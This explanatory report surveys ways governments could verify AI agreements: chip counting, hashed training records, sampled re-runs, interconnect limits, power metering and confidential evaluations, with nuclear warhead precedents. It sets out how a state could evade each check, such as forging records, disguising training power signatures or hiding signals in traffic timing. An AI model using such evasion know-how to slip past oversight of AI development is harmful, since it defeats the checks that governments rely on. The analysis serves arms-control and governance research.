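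They explain the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts their marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts again. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was because he never saw how many marbles those two buckets started with.

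*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) develops this into a test that uses a beam of neutrons. The host secretly loads each set of detectors with a negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector randomly chooses which detectors go behind which warhead. When the beam passes through a genuine warhead, the image and the negative add up to a uniform count, as if nothing had been in the way.

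A host could prepare a negative that matched a fake warhead, but would have to guess which warhead the inspector would test with it. With one reference warhead and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round. The chance of escaping all five rounds is one in 32, so Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95 percent.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel. Their detectors contained droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. The test confirmed objects that matched the reference and could identify those that differed significantly. However, it used only one angle and one neutron energy, and a real inspection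 would need a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one the inspectors chose from a deployed missile. Secrecy also depends on the host's honesty, because a mismatch leaves a partial image on the detectors, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

No treaty has adopted either technique, mainly because no treaty has required inspectors to authenticate warheads. New START limited only deployed weapons, and it expired before the two governments agreed on anything covering warheads in storage. Specialists are still practising for a negotiation on warhead inspections. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a tabletop exercise on inspecting warheads without endangering classified information.

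### Counting chips and inspecting sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task of checking a rival's AI work into four parts. Inspectors must establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so excellent checks on declared work are of little use if it can hide a data centre.

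Many current ideas go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed monitoring the chips that developers use for training. Inspectors could begin with little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that they visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. To find undeclared chips, governments would track production. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make suitable chips, so officials could enter each chip in a directory of owners as it left the factory. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, and governments might never locate some of them.

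Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of all of them, because evidence on a single chip would expose a forbidden run. Shavit calculated that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, about 60 random inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days. The same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, in the same time would require about 24,000 inspections a year.

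Shavit also estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million advanced chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate now looks low, because *AI 2040* projects nearly seven times as much computing power for the start of 2029 as he assumed. The same method would then take about 1,500 inspectors, which is still a small force by arms control standards, but governments would have to let them in.

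### Committing to training records

A chip count does not show what the chips have been used for. To prove how it used them, a developer has to commit to one account of its work before it knows which parts the inspectors will check. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, but nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash.

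Shavit's scheme would use hashes in this way:

1. Before training, the developer gives the inspectors a hash of the data and settings it plans to use.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory and stores a hash of the copy. One copy every ten days or so would be enough.
3. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data in order and "checkpoints", which are copies of the model saved along the way.
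4. Inspectors select chips at random, check them for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. The developer takes the matching records to a secure facility that both sides trust. Computers there confirm that the records fit the hashes and repeat part of the training.
6. The facility tells the inspectors only whether the records passed and whether the run obeyed the rules.

The first step does not work well for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training, through its own attempts at a task. This mattered little in 2023, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

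*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the developer would keep the original traffic in case they asked for some of it to be checked in a secure facility. A developer could still train a secret model inside but would have difficulty getting it out. A gateway would also alter the timing and labels of messages, since a smuggler could hide a signal in either. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Their paper presents a design and leaves re-running the data centre's work to others.

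### Re-running a random sample

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original. Inspectors could instead divide the run into segments, each lying between two checkpoints, and select some at random. The secure facility would start from the earlier checkpoint, train on the recorded data and see whether it arrived close to the later one. If a fraction q of the segments are false and the facility checks k of them, then:

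chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If 5 percent of the records from a training run are false and the facility checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The number of checks needed for that chance hardly depends on the length of the run, but it rises quickly as the share of false records shrinks.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
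|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1%, similar to the Trilateral Initiative's standard | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

These figures hold only if the facility recognizes every false segment it checks. If it recognized only half of them, 60 checks would find a 5 percent lie about 78 percent of the time. False segments are hard to recognize because small hardware variations prevent even an honest run from repeating exactly, so the test has to allow some difference. Researchers have already forged records that passed earlier versions of the test. A government might also spend more on a forgery than the original run cost, and Shavit left open how to design a test that could withstand this. He suggested that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the developer must commit to its records without knowing how inspectors will examine them.

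The facility would also need a lot of computing power. If the earlier example of a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, were divided into 10,000 segments, 60 segments would be 0.6 percent of the work, or about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A facility with 1,000 of the same chips would need about 54 days to repeat 60 segments and almost nine months to repeat 299. The two governments' shared facility would need many thousands of modern chips to check several companies' runs promptly.

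### Limiting links and metering power

Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical without examining code. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips answering customers' questions send out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within groups and slow ones between them. Inspectors would need to see the cabling and watch for changes, but the company's models and methods would stay private.

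A group of 128 chips like those in the earlier example could perform about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, far less than a frontier training run requires. A company could still use the group to train a small model or modify an existing one. The limit would also weaken if researchers found ways to train with less communication between distant chips, and Scher and Thiergart expect progress on this.

Power meters offer another check from outside. During training, a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a meter to detect this rhythm, and identified almost every training run that the operator had not disguised. An operator could hide some training, but in small-scale trials the most effective disguise required roughly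 two to four times as much computing power. The power readings were simulated rather than taken from a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm could be mistaken for training.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports measurements from a real Nvidia chip. The monitor learned from a recording of the declared work and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use, typically within three seconds. However, a monitor trained on a faulty recording can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. The test also used only one chip running a small model, which does not show how well the method would work across a data centre.

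### Proving which model took the test

Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which could prove that a rival's evaluation score belongs to the right model. The developer encrypts its model, the evaluator encrypts the questions, and both inspect the program that will run the test. The chip decrypts the files only for that program. It then signs a statement linking the model's hash to its score on that set of questions. Inspectors can compare the hash with that of the model the developer is using.

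A confidential evaluation hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Baker and colleagues write that the program running the test could release as little as a pass or fail, so the evaluator could extract almost nothing else. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted such evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools. But Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break into the current versions of the technology.

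Even a perfect signature would not show whether the test was any good. A machine limited to agreed questions could also miss unexpected dangers, and so could METR's questionnaire. Human testers could follow up on surprising answers, but they would see more of the company's secrets.

The methods therefore protect different information and leave different openings for a covert project:

| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Readiness | What a covert project could still do |
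|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting sites | How many chips there are and where | Everything the chips compute | Usable now, if governments allow visits | Use smuggled or untracked chips at a secret site |
| Hashing records | That the developer cannot later change its account | The records themselves | Hashing is routine, but the chip software and network devices need work | Train on chips or in data centres outside the system |
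| Re-running segments | Whether sampled parts of the account are true | Data, methods and weights | Needs a trusted facility and better protection against forgery | Forge records, or tell a lie too small for the sample |
| Limiting links | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | Code, data and weights | Needs minor changes to existing equipment and constant monitoring | Train small models, or use methods that need less communication |
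| Metering power or current | Whether activity resembles the declared work | Code, data and weights | Simulations and a one-chip experiment | Pay more to disguise the training |
| Attesting evaluations | Which model received which score | Weights and questions | Pilots exist, but a state might defeat current chips | Keep a more capable model elsewhere |

### Who builds the checking equipment

Every method that relies on a machine shares the Trilateral Initiative's unsolved problem. American companies design many of the leading AI chips, so Chinese officials could suspect that a chip would report false results or leak secrets to Washington. American officials would worry that Chinese engineers had tampered with the equipment in a Chinese data centre. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that there may be no organization that every country would trust to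 look closely at its AI work.

Taking a chip apart would not prove that it has no hidden flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which concludes that no single technique is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a flaw in a purchased component, make tiny changes to the silicon, or swap one chip for another inside its package, and a software update could not fix any of these.

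*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways to build equipment that rivals might accept. They could examine an existing design, develop a new one together, oversee its production, or use duplicate or competing designs. With competing designs, each government could supply its own processor and accept a result only if both processors produced it. A single rigged processor could then block an honest result but could not get a false one accepted.

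Nuclear scientists have tried very simple equipment. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) described a warhead detector that stored its secret data on punched cards and was built around the 6502, a processor from the era of early home computers. The chip's designers could not have planned to sabotage an arms inspection decades later. Such a processor can analyse radiation readings, but it could never re-run part of a frontier model's training.

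AI verification could still rely partly on simple parts. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical cable, on the line that carries hashes to the inspectors. The developer could then read everything the inspectors received and confirm that it contained only the right hashes. Neither side would have to trust the other's processor. The facility that re-ran the training would still need advanced chips, but guards from both countries could make sure that only its verdict left the building.

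In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install special hardware and build a facility that both sides had checked. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The experiments and designs of 2026 are a start, but nobody has tested a complete system against a state that was trying to defeat it.

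An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely mostly on site visits, chip records and information from people. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These methods could also help find a hidden data centre, which meters and hashes at declared sites cannot do. Whether they worked would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. A large secret project would need many engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but a small group modifying an existing model would be much harder to expose.

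Governments could test the equipment before trusting it with secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that even a small number of prototype machines could support evaluations that other countries could verify. The United States and China could start with an open-weight model whose correct score both already knew, and invite each other's engineers to try to make the machine report a false score. If the engineers succeeded, both governments would learn of the flaw without either losing a secret.
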